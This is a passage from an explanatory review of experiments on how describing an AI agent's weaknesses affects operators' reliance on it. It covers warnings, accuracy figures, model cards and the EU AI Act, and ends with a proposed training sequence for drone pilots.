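Forgetting is a more likely reason. The pilot in the example never changes her mind without new trials because the arithmetic assumes a perfect memory. A real reader may forget most of a long list and return to what they believed before. Or the pilot might still put the rate at 0.60 but hold that belief less firmly. If the belief counted for only two trials instead of ten, a single success would raise her estimate to 2.2/3, or 0.73, and she would start using the mode.

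The clips also could not produce the hot stove effect, because everyone judged the same scenes in each session, whether or not they would have used the systems on the road. The average could therefore return to normal while a few people kept avoiding the systems altogether.

In the aircraft game, the groups' strategies grew more alike by the last two rounds. Players who knew Auto from practice also came to use it less, which suggests that the readers had not wrongly ruled out a good mode. The control group also began to give the agent the dangerous work, so much of what looked like caution in the readers was a plan that other players adopted with experience.

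The convergence is weaker evidence against a lasting attachment to the safe plan, because all three groups may have found a plan that worked well enough and stopped looking. They also played for only 16 minutes in total, which gave them little time to find a better one.

Few other experiments could show how long caution lasts. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study had one session, and the median number of trials was 30. Only ten studies gave participants in any condition feedback on whether their decisions were right, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial.

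## When does knowing an AI's weaknesses improve performance?

Learning about an AI's weaknesses can also make people better at working with it. In several experiments, people who knew where or how often an AI fails did better than people who didn't, and showed little sign of rejecting more of its good advice. These results are evidence against the idea that describing limits generally makes operators too cautious. They are compatible with the finding that a long list of limitations made drivers quicker to take control, because a long list may affect readers differently from a single usable fact.

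### Why it matters whether an operator can recognise the weakness

Knowing an AI's weakness helps most when the operator can tell which cases it affects. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, 50 of which need intervention, an operator with a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.25 misses 12.5 failures and steps in unnecessarily 237.5 times, on average.

Suppose the operator then reads that the agent fails only in fog. Fog occurs in 100 of the cases, including all 50 failures. The operator can now leave the agent alone in clear weather and judge the foggy cases as before. Misses stay at 12.5, but false alarms fall to 12.5, because the operator now judges only 50 cases that don't need intervention. Over all 1,000 cases, sensitivity (d′) rises from 1.35 to about 2.9. The operator could also take over whenever there is fog, which would produce no misses and 50 false alarms. This policy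 is better if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm.

An operator who reads only that the agent "may make mistakes" has no reason to treat one case differently from another, so they can only step in more often everywhere or carry on as before. A specific warning, such as that the agent makes mistakes in fog, is no better if the operator can't see whether there is fog.

### One specific weakness

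*Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of describing a single weakness in a task where the situation keeps changing while the operator decides what to do. Some participants learned about a specific weakness of the AI that supported them, including where it could make errors, while others used the AI without learning about the weakness. The second of the two experiments was more demanding and added a group that worked without an AI.

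Participants who knew about the AI's weakness performed better than those who didn't, particularly when the AI erred. After working with the AI, they trusted it about as much as the others did. In the second experiment, people with AI support also did better than people without it, so ignoring the AI would have hurt performance.

If the informed participants had doubted the AI in every case, they would have handled its errors better but done worse when it was right. Their performance improved overall, so any such loss was smaller than the gain, though a small one is possible. Trust may also have dipped at first and recovered as people saw the AI work.

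*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites this study and predicts that such guidance will be most useful when people and AI are good at different kinds of cases. For example, an operator who performs no better than the AI in fog gains nothing by taking over there.

An older study suggests that explaining why an automated aid might err can also make people rely on it too much. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had read an explanation of why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

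People may forgive an error more easily when they understand its cause. They would then be less likely to abandon a good system after one mistake, but also more likely to keep using a bad one. Participants in Rieger and colleagues' study avoided this problem, perhaps because they knew where errors could occur as well as why. Nobody has compared the two kinds of explanation in the same task, so this is a guess.

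### A figure for each case

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) studied the effect of telling people how well an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Their 225 participants worked on fake reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people notice the AI's failures. They could also improve it by leading people to rely on the AI more where it was more accurate, which is the opposite of excess caution.

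Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) took this further in *Beyond Predictions* by attaching a figure to each piece of advice. Their 272 participants, recruited online, read survey data about people in California and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. They practised on ten people and then judged 40 more for a bonus. After every answer, they learned whether they had been right. The AI was right about 32 of the 40.

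There were five groups of roughly 50 people:

- one worked without the AI;
- one saw only the AI's predictions;
- one also learned at the start that the AI was right 80% of the time;
- one saw the AI's confidence in each prediction;
- one saw the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar individuals.

To produce the last figure, the researchers trained a second model to predict when the first would be wrong. This model sorted people into groups, and the screen showed the share of each group that the first model had judged correctly. The second model was only 66% accurate. The researchers also chose the cases so that half of the first model's errors came with a misleading confidence or accuracy figure above 80%.

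The table gives the odds that participants followed the AI, relative to people who saw only its predictions. A value of 2 means the odds doubled, so someone who would otherwise have followed 90% of the good advice would follow about 95% of it.

| | Told "80% accurate" | Saw confidence | Saw accuracy for similar individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 1.32 | 2.06 | 2.23 |
| AI wrong, with a low figure | 1.38 (not significant) | 0.61 | 0.55 |
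| AI wrong, with a high figure | 1.31 (not significant) | 2.79 | 1.88 |

Participants who saw a figure for each case followed good advice more often, and followed bad advice less often when the figure was low, so they became better at telling when to rely on the AI. Participants who knew only the overall accuracy followed the AI somewhat more whether it was right or wrong, which looks like a general shift toward relying on it.

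The bottom row shows that when the figure was high but the AI was wrong, people who saw it were more likely to be misled than people who saw no figure. Behzad and colleagues suggest that showing the accuracy for similar individuals calibrated trust slightly better than showing the confidence score, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed wrong advice.

The effect on scores was small. People without the AI got 78.0% right, and people who saw only its predictions got 79.0%. Those who also saw its confidence got 82.5%, and those who saw its accuracy for similar individuals got 81.5%. Someone who always followed the AI would have got 80%.

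Behzad and colleagues compared the scores only with those of the group that had no AI, so their test doesn't separate the benefit of knowing an AI's weaknesses from the benefit of having an AI. The gap between people who saw the AI's accuracy for similar individuals and people who saw only its predictions was 2.5 percentage points. Judging by the spread of scores and the size of the groups, that is about one and a half standard errors, which is too little to rule out chance. The evidence that the accuracy figures changed which advice people followed is much stronger than the evidence that they raised scores.

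Participants saw, for example, that the AI was 82.5% accurate for similar individuals, without being told what made those people similar or given a description of the AI's weaknesses. The researchers considered showing them the whole second model, which had 517 nodes, but decided it would be overwhelming. An accuracy figure is easier to use than a document because nobody has to remember a description and decide whether it applies. However, this approach works only if someone can calculate a figure for each case.

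An earlier experiment with an older image-recognition model also found that case-by-case figures helped. Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, asked 201 people to identify plants and animals. All of them saw the AI's suggestions in order of likelihood, and about half also saw the probability that the AI gave each one. Those who saw the probabilities were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. Both groups would have done better by always accepting the AI's first suggestion, which was right 59% of the time.

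### Warnings about errors in a medical task

A warning that doesn't identify the doubtful cases can still help if people can spot the errors themselves. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments. Participants classified images of fictitious tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on whether most cells were dark or light. An AI's recommendation appeared above each of the first 60 samples. It was wrong on ten of them, all with the same mixture of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

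The first experiment had 175 students. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure. The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The third, with 243 participants, repeated the second and added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI.

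The table gives the average number of mistakes per person in the first 60 samples, calculated from the error rates that Vicente and Matute report for each mixture of colours.

| | Mistakes in the 10 cases where the AI was wrong | Mistakes in the 50 cases where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: no figure | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 1.3 | 0.8 |
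| Experiment 2: no warning | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Experiment 2: warning | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Experiment 3: warning | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Experiment 3: warning, no AI | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The last column shows whether people who had read about errors rejected more correct advice. They did so slightly more often in all three experiments, but the differences are small enough that they could come from rounding in the published error rates. Vicente and Matute state that the groups in the first experiment did not differ when the advice was correct. In the first two experiments, the warnings prevented more than one mistake per person and added at most a fraction of one.

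The benefit was less consistent than the first two experiments suggest. In the third, the same general warning made no significant difference while people had the AI's help. Both groups that used the AI made far more mistakes in the difficult cases than people who worked without it.

After the AI was switched off, people who had read the warning got 15% of the troublesome kind of sample wrong, compared with 24% of those who had used the AI without the warning and 6% of those who had never had the AI. Only the unwarned group differed significantly from the group that had never had the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still helped, but testing its effect requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups, and those did not differ significantly.

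The data also don't fully support the advice to emphasise errors over accuracy. The "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer mistakes than the group given no figure, but only in the second half of the assisted samples. In that half, its number of mistakes did not differ significantly from that of the "80% correct" group (p = .997).

More importantly, the task was too easy to test whether a warning makes people too cautious. People without the AI classified about 97% of the first 60 samples correctly, while the AI was right about 83% of the time. A typical participant who ignored the AI would have outperformed it, so ignoring it would not have been under-trust as Okamura and Yamada define it. The experiments show that a warning can reduce over-reliance, but not how the same warning would affect people who need the AI.

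The figures may have given people too low an opinion of the AI. At the end of the first experiment, participants estimated how often it had been wrong, which was 16.7% of the time. People who received no figure estimated 22.3% on average, those who read "20% wrong" estimated 27.3%, and those who read "80% correct" estimated 35%. Vicente and Matute do not report whether these differences were significant. The estimates in the "80% correct" group varied widely, so some people may have confused the error rate with the accuracy.

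### Warnings that lower trust too far, or not at all

Other researchers have found that information about errors can make people less willing to use an AI. Vicente and Matute describe experiments by Kim and Song (2020, 2023), who gave people advice from an AI on a desert survival exercise. Participants who saw a figure for the AI's performance trusted it less and were less likely to accept its suggestions than those who saw none. It made no difference whether they read that the AI was 80% accurate or had a 20% error rate.

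In Behzad and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people followed the AI more after learning that it was 80% accurate. They could practise with it and learned after each answer whether they were right. They got 22% of the answers wrong on their own, so the practice and feedback may have shown them that 80% was better than they could expect to do alone. People who read an accuracy figure with nothing to compare it with may judge it against perfection. No experiment has tested this explanation.

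Gaba and colleagues (2024) provide a clearer example of unjustified distrust. According to Vicente and Matute, participants who saw an explicit warning about bias were less likely to trust a model that was fair. The warning was false for that model, so the result doesn't show that accurate documentation has the same effect. But commercial products carry much the same general warnings whether the system is good or bad, and readers can't tell which kind a warning refers to.

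Sometimes a negative description has no effect on expectations. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *"AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same"*, told people that an AI would adapt the interface of a letter-recognition task, although there was no AI. They told some participants that the AI would improve their performance and others that it would worsen it. Participants had high expectations either way, and a second study confirmed that the negative description did not lower them.

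Vicente and Matute have since found in two experiments that negative information can change behaviour, but their third experiment shows that it doesn't do so reliably. They also cite Vered and colleagues (2023), whose participants learned about an AI's limits and sources of error but still followed its incorrect recommendations. A warning therefore may not make readers more cautious, let alone too cautious.

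### Telling people to stay sceptical

A better test of excess caution needs an AI that is more accurate than its users. Peters and Scharlau (2025) used such an AI in *Interacting with fallible AI*, which reports four experiments with a total of 131 people. Some participants sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out from examples. The others judged whether images of faces and objects were photographs or AI-generated fakes. Everyone first classified 216 images alone. In a second session at least a day later, they again classified 216 images, this time with advice that supposedly came from an AI.

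The AI's advice was about 90% accurate in the first three blocks of the second session, fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, and then returned to 90%. All participants learned that the AI was very good at the task but could make errors. One group's instructions only encouraged them to use its advice. The other group's instructions also advised them to stay cautious, to decide for themselves when to rely on the AI, and to treat their own intuition as a useful sign of possible errors.

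The instruction to be cautious made almost no difference to what people did:

| | Told to stay cautious | Told to use the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Accepted incorrect advice | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Correct answers overall | 79.2% | 79.4% |

The last row is calculated from the researchers' counts of accepted and rejected advice. The same counts imply that people were right about 66% of the time working alone and the advice was right about 80% of the time. So the AI helped both groups a great deal, but neither did better than they would have by always following its advice.

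Peters and Scharlau also compared each person's second session with their first, using d′, which here measures how well people told the two types of image apart. With correct advice, d′ rose by about 1.5 in the group told to use the advice and by about 1.4 in the group told to stay cautious, and their analysis indicates that this difference was probably real. With incorrect advice, d′ fell by 0.68 and 0.64 respectively, which was not a clear difference. They conclude that telling people to stay cautious increased under-reliance and reduced over-reliance slightly at most.

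We would expect this pattern if the warning made people too cautious, but the effect was tiny. The raw acceptance rates do not support that explanation, as a statistical comparison favoured no difference between the groups. The instruction to be cautious seemed to help in one of the four experiments, and in the other three it made no difference or slightly worsened performance.

### Disclaimers and doubts from language models

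Peters and Scharlau liken their instruction to the disclaimers beside chatbots, which typically ask users to check the answers because they may be wrong. They cite two studies of such disclaimers, which had different results. Metzger and colleagues (2024) found that a disclaimer shown before a conversation did not change people's attitudes to a language model's answers, while Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that disclaimers reduced over-reliance. The disclaimer in the second study stayed on the screen throughout, which may be why it had an effect, but the studies also differed in other ways.

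A language model can also express doubt about a particular answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and were more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy improved because people followed fewer wrong answers, although they still followed some. Impersonal expressions such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

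Better accuracy means that the model's expressions of doubt did more good than harm on those questions, but people may still have accepted fewer correct answers than before. The misleadingly high figures in the income task led people to follow bad answers. Similarly, a model that expresses doubt where it is usually right would discourage people from following good ones.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested three ways of making people more careful, including a disclaimer, that were meant to help them follow good advice from a language model and reject bad advice. The 400 participants answered difficult logic questions and estimated quantities in pictures, first alone and then again after seeing the model's advice. All three methods reduced over-reliance but generally did not make people's reliance more appropriate.

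A researcher who had measured only over-reliance in that experiment would have called the interventions a success.

### Which differences between the studies matter?

The table compares the four studies that give the most detail or address the question most directly. The accuracy figures are for people working without the AI and for the AI by itself.

| | Rieger and colleagues | Behzad and colleagues | Vicente and Matute | Peters and Scharlau |
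|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about weaknesses | One specific weakness | Accuracy for similar individuals | Error rate or general warning | General advice to stay cautious |
| Could people recognise a likely error? | Probably | From the figure, for half of the errors | Yes, from the image | Often not |
| Did the information include strengths? | No | Yes | In some versions | Yes |
| Practice | Experience during the task | Ten cases with the AI, and feedback throughout | Without the AI | A first session without the AI |
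| Accuracy of people and AI | People did better with AI support under high demands | 78% and 80% | 97% and 83% | 66% and 80% |
| Use of good advice | Any loss was smaller than the gain | Increased | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |

The studies used different tasks, so the table can only suggest why their results differ. To show that one feature matters, researchers have to vary it while keeping the rest the same.

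Behzad and colleagues tested whether it matters how specific the information is. They gave one group the AI's overall accuracy and other groups a figure for each case, keeping the AI, task and practice the same. Only low figures for individual cases made people follow less of the AI's bad advice. This supports the idea that specific information improves discernment, but the study compared two kinds of number. Nobody has compared a document that describes one recognisable weakness with a document that lists many.

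The same experiment shows that people need an accurate signal when they choose, because the figures helped when they were low for an error and did harm when they were high for one. It doesn't show whether people can recognise a weakness they have only read about. Rieger and colleagues' results suggest that they can, at least for one weakness in one task.

There is less evidence about stating strengths. Neither Kim and Song nor Vicente and Matute found a significant difference between "80% correct" and "20% wrong", but those are two wordings of the same fact, whereas a description of where an agent does well adds a new one. Such a description might prevent excess caution by showing people when to leave the agent alone, as the high figures in the income task seem to have done, but no one has tested this by adding strengths to an otherwise identical list of weaknesses. Adding strengths may also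 have unwanted effects. In the aircraft game, a described strength seems to have led readers to a safe plan that kept them from the highest scores.

The role of practice is also conjecture. In the income task, everyone who had the AI's help practised with it and received feedback, so the experiment can't show whether the figures would have worked without practice.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing whether the pattern of an AI's errors matters. Its 577 participants saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

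People bid less after seeing more failures, with averages of 27, 24 and 21 cents. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, but the difference was not significant (p = .161).

Participants seem to have undervalued the best tool most. A tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth up to 45 cents per attempt, and they bid 18 cents less than that. A tool that succeeds half the time is worth up to 25 cents, and they bid only 4 cents less. These values assume that the tool would succeed as often for participants as it had in the demonstration. Participants had to write their own instructions for it, so some may have bid low because they doubted their ability or wanted to avoid the effort.

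Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI with strange weaknesses as long as they can see clearly where it is weak. They could not test this because both patterns of weakness in their study were about equally easy to notice. They propose varying both which tasks the AI fails on and how easily people can learn the AI's pattern of failures.

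## How can limits be documented without deterring useful reliance?

Leaving an agent's weaknesses out of its documentation would not prevent excess caution, because operators would discover them when something went wrong. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues found that people who see an aid make unexplained errors can distrust it even where it is reliable. Operators also value knowing how an agent works. In the aircraft game, 23 of the 60 participants told Bowers and colleagues that understanding how the agent chose its paths and targets helped them predict what it would do. European law will also soon require documentation of limits for some systems.

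### What model cards and the law ask for

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes that developers release each machine-learning model with a card of one or two pages. Its nine sections cover the model's basic details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Developers break the results down by group or condition, because a good average can hide poor performance in some cases. One sample card describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. When it labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. The paper suggests that the program would suit an app that looks for fun moments in pictures, where finding smiles matters more than noticing their absence.

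Mitchell and colleagues list developers, policymakers, organisations choosing a system and people affected by its outputs among the intended readers of model cards, but not operators who supervise a system from minute to minute. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) mentions a related concern, that the cards may serve practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. Mitchell and colleagues left the question of how readers interpret and use the cards to later research.

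*Article 13* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider of a system classed as high-risk to give instructions to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The instructions must cover the system's capabilities as well as its limitations, including its expected accuracy and any known circumstances that may affect it. A list of failures alone would therefore not meet the requirement. But Article 13 doesn't require the provider to state how accurately people do the same work without the system, which an operator needs to know to decide whether a person or the system should do it.

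*Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, requires providers to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions, and override or stop it. These people must also be enabled to remain aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much. The article doesn't mention relying on it too little.

*Article 13* and *Article 14* will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Under the original timetable, all the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Organisations also no longer have to ensure that their staff know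 enough about AI, but they must take measures to support that knowledge.

### Say when the weakness appears

A warning that names a condition gives readers a reason to distrust the agent only when that condition holds. The condition has to be narrow enough to exclude most of the cases the agent can handle.

Describing a limit too broadly can give drivers reason to take over when they don't need to. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of partly automated cars that used a simulated drive with five bends, five traffic jams, five foggy areas and five stretches of worn lane markings. The automation coped with four of each five and partly or fully switched itself off in the other. A driver who had read only that it may fail in bends, traffic, fog and on worn markings would have had reason to take over 20 times, 16 of them unnecessarily.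 "Sharp bends" and "dense fog" would be better descriptions, provided that drivers could tell how sharp or dense was too much.

Sometimes the operator can't see the true limit. The simulated car's steering stopped working in bends when the sideways acceleration became too great. One display in the study turned this limit into advice a driver could use: "Sharp bend, reduce speed to 85 km/h".

The best evidence for warning operators about a specific condition is Rieger and colleagues' study of one weakness. The study compared a specific warning with no warning, so it doesn't show that a specific warning causes less excess caution than a vague one.

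### Give the agent's failure rate and the operator's

Stating how often the agent fails saves readers from guessing, although they may give a small risk too much weight. Adding the human failure rate for the same cases gives them something to compare it with.

Kim and Song's experiments with accuracy figures and a similar one by Behzad and colleagues had conflicting results, and neither team isolated the effect of adding a human failure rate. To test that effect, researchers could give all readers the agent's failure rate and only half of them the human rate, then compare how often each group takes over tasks that the agent does better.

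Writers may not have enough data to estimate the rates they want to give. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals, which widen as developers divide their tests among more conditions. If an agent fails once in 50 foggy test flights, the observed rate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from less than 0.1% to almost 11%, so reporting "one failure in 50 test flights" would be more honest than reporting "2%". The human rate also depends on who was measured, so a figure for experienced pilots could lead a beginner to take over too often.

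### Add an action and a strength

If a document describes a weakness without saying what to do about it, the obvious response is to avoid the system. Mitchell and colleagues give a more helpful example, a notice that restricts a program to black-and-white images and directs readers to another program for colour ones. Advising drivers to slow down before a sharp bend is better still, because they can do so with the automation on.

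In the closest test, a driving study by Zheng and colleagues, people used cruise control for more of the drive when a lesson on its limits also explained their own role. The lesson covered responsibility in general, so the study doesn't show whether each limit needs its own instruction.

Describing a system's strengths should give readers a reason to use it, but it matters which strengths and for what purpose. In the aircraft game, many people who had read about the agent's strengths still settled on the safe plan. Documentation for that game could also explain that the team can earn the time bonus only if the human shares the danger. This is also a limitation, but knowing it would encourage players to take more risk.

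### Keep the list short and the explanations usable

A long list of limits can make failure seem more likely than it is. DeGuzman and Donmez's limitation video made viewers more inclined to take over than their responsibility video did. But the videos differed in message as well as in the number of situations they covered, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Article 13 makes brevity harder because it calls for instructions that are both "concise" and "complete". A provider could give the deployer a full reference document and prepare a shorter one for operators. The short version should prioritize limits that are common or dangerous and that the operator can act on. Writers can also group causes by what the operator will notice. For example, "if the camera picture is washed out or blurred" might cover glare, fog and a dirty lens.

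Readers of a shortened list may assume that everything it leaves out is safe, as two viewers of the limitation video seem to have done. The list could end with the combined failure rate for all the causes it omits.

Writers can omit formulas that are too complex to use, like those behind Auto in the aircraft game, and still include an explanation. For instance, the agent's rule for choosing which quarter of the map to search fits in one sentence.

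Readers also differ in what they need. Participants with experience of AI found some technical details useful, such as what information the agent receives. Some without that experience wrongly believed that all machine-learning systems keep learning as people use them. Stating that the agent does not learn from the operator's commands would correct this. Bowers and colleagues suggest studying whether to match the level of technical detail to the reader. All their readers received the formulas, so the experiment can't show whether leaving them out would have made people more willing to try Auto.

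### Show limits while people are deciding

If a system shows a limit when it applies, operators don't have to remember it. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested two kinds of information that a system can show during a task. In each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles based on their travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

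Participants completed half the missions with a basic display of how the program weighted the three criteria. In the other half, a fuller display also showed its calculations. For example, if the program had not accounted for rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from that vehicle's chart. About half of the participants also saw each recommendation labeled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned beforehand that these labels meant 90% and 60%.

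The table gives the averages for participants who did not see the confidence labels.

| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 85% | 91% |
| Rejected incorrect advice | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

In this experiment, a negative criterion means that participants lean towards accepting the advice, whereas for an operator supervising an agent it means leaning towards intervening. With the fuller display, participants rejected 9% of the correct advice instead of 15%, and were no worse at rejecting incorrect advice. They also trusted the program more.

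Tatasciore and colleagues warn that transparency may lead people to rely too much on incorrect advice, because participants leaned more towards agreeing with the fuller display. But the advice was right three times out of four, so some leaning towards it was justified. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the formula for the best criterion gives about −0.61 with the basic display and −0.50 with the fuller one. By this rough calculation from group averages, participants were too sceptical with both displays, and the fuller display removed most of their excess scepticism.

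The confidence labels had no significant overall effect on accuracy. They changed how readily participants accepted the program's advice, but not how well participants distinguished good advice from bad. When advice was labeled "somewhat" confident, participants accepted 87% of the correct advice and rejected 74% of the incorrect advice. When it was labeled "highly" confident, they accepted 91% of the correct advice and rejected 64% of the incorrect advice.

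The same formula suggests that people were about as sceptical as they should have been when the program was less confident (−0.23, compared with a best value of −0.22). When it was highly confident, they were much too sceptical (−0.53, compared with a best value of −1.22). The second comparison is less precise because only five of the highly confident recommendations in each set of 100 missions were wrong.

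The fuller display may have worked better because it let people find the error themselves, whereas a label only showed how likely an error was. The program also seems to have improved accuracy only with the fuller display. In practice missions without the program, participants chose correctly 82% to 84% of the time. Their overall accuracy was no higher with the program and the basic display, but rose to about 87% with the fuller one. Learning may have affected this comparison, because the practice missions came first.

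An earlier experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2023) comes closer to testing documentation. As Tatasciore and colleagues recount, participants were told how reliable a program was before each block of missions. They rejected more correct advice when the program was less reliable, but this effect was smaller when they could see more of its reasoning. Showing a program's reasoning during the task may therefore reduce the caution caused by describing its reliability beforehand. But the program really was less reliable in those blocks, so participants could also have learned this from using it. Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), moreover, found that transparency made people worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

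Monsaingeon and colleagues tested a display that warned drivers when an automated car was approaching its limits. For three weeks, 40 drivers used a simulated car with either this display or a basic one. The warnings appeared as a yellow or red cloud with the cause and the recommended action, and the car also used sounds and vibrations to signal that it was handing back control. Trust grew more among drivers who received the warnings (p = .017), so showing people a system's limits doesn't have to make them trust it less. These drivers also knew more about some of the limits, but they reported a higher workload and stayed in their lane better only in fog. Because the researchers had told everyone to keep the automation on as much as possible, the study couldn't show whether the warnings affected willingness to use it.

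### Rewriting a warning

Suppose the documentation for an inspection drone contains the warning "The agent may fail in poor visibility." A more useful version might read as follows, with all the figures invented for this example:

> Operators should fly inspections themselves in dense fog (visibility below 200 metres), where version 4 of the agent fails on 30 inspections in 100 and trained pilots fail on 12. They should leave the agent on in mist (200 metres to 1 kilometre), where it fails on 3 in 100 and pilots fail on 6, and in clear weather, where it fails on 1 in 100 and pilots fail on 3.

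Over 1,000 inspections, of which 50 take place in dense fog, 100 in mist and 850 in clear weather, the expected results depend on what the operator does:

| What the operator does | Inspections by hand | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the agent on throughout, having read no warning | 0 | 26.5 |
| Reads the short warning and takes over in fog and mist | 150 | 20.5 |
| Reads the short warning and stops using the agent | 1,000 | 37.5 |
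| Follows the longer statement | 50 | 17.5 |

The short warning is better than silence for a reader who applies it only to poor visibility, but worse for one who stops using the agent altogether. The longer statement is better than either the short warning or silence because it distinguishes fog, where the agent fails, from mist, where it does better than a pilot. The table treats all failures as equally serious. If the agent's failures in mist usually destroyed the drone, while a pilot's only meant repeating the inspection, flying by hand in mist could be the better choice, and the statement would need to explain that.

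Stating the human failure rate alongside the agent's matters most in mist. With the weighting curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for losses, the agent's stated failure rate of 3% counts as about 8%. A pilot who knows from experience that she fails 6% of the time, and gives that figure its true weight, would wrongly take over. If she reads both rates and overweights both, the 6% counts as about 12%, and the agent still looks better.

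### When documentation goes out of date

A limitation that was correct when written can cause under-reliance after developers fix the problem. Suppose version 5 of the drone's agent fails on 5 in 100 inspections in dense fog. Pilots who still follow the old statement will take over in dense fog and fail on 12 in 100. Over 1,000 inspections, the team will have 17.5 failures instead of 14. The pilots are unlikely to discover the improvement themselves, because they never see the new version fly in dense fog.

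Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the problem using Perspective API's toxicity classifier, which scores how toxic a comment is. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing terms such as "gay" and "lesbian", but the developers had reduced this bias by version 5. A moderator who knew only the first version's results might keep checking such comments by hand unnecessarily. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend updating the model card with every release and noting the version, so that readers can tell which version has each known fault.

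Updates can also introduce new weaknesses. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update can make an AI more accurate but the team's performance worse, if the AI's new behaviour conflicts with what users have learned to expect. Suppose version 5 of the drone's agent improves in dense fog but now fails on 9 in 100 inspections in mist. Working alone, it would have 20 failures in 1,000 inspections, down from 26.5. But pilots who followed the version 4 statement would have 23.5 failures, up from 17.5, because they would take over in dense fog and leave the agent on in mist. A revised statement telling them to leave the agent on in dense fog and take over in mist would bring the total down to 17.

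Article 13 requires a system's instructions to describe any changes the provider had planned when it first assessed whether the system met the rules. The instructions must also be correct, so a provider that makes an unplanned improvement would presumably have to revise them.

Deleting an old warning may not be enough, because operators who remember it have little reason to read the document again. The provider could send them a short update, such as "Version 5 handles dense fog better than pilots do. You can now leave the agent on." The update would need to reach operators who had stopped using the agent in fog as well as those who use it every day.

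## Can practice and feedback correct the caution?

A better document can tell operators when to leave an agent on, but those who still avoid a mode will not see it work. Practice can give them a chance to see that. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with structured practice and free exploration, in which operators try whatever they like with the agent, but they did not test this combination.

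Interviews with the participants suggest that the two kinds of preparation teach different things. Eight people who had read the document referred repeatedly to the agent's internal rules to explain its actions, compared with four people in the other groups. Fifteen members of the practice group described the agent by how it behaved, compared with eight readers. But 11 members of the control group, who had only flown the scored rounds, also did this, so people may learn it from the task itself without practising first.

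### A possible training sequence

Bowers and colleagues do not specify what each part of the training should contain. For pilots of an inspection drone, it might look like this:

1. Pilots read a short document that gives the agent's failure rate and their own in each condition.
2. They predict what the agent will do in set cases, then see what it does and learn the rule behind it.
3. They fly every mode without stakes, including any they would rather avoid, and then explore freely.
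4. They meet failures that the trainer has planted.
5. They review the results for each mode, including what the agent would have done when they took over.
6. They start real work.

Several experiments have tested parts of this sequence, but none has tested all of it.

### Predicting what the agent will do

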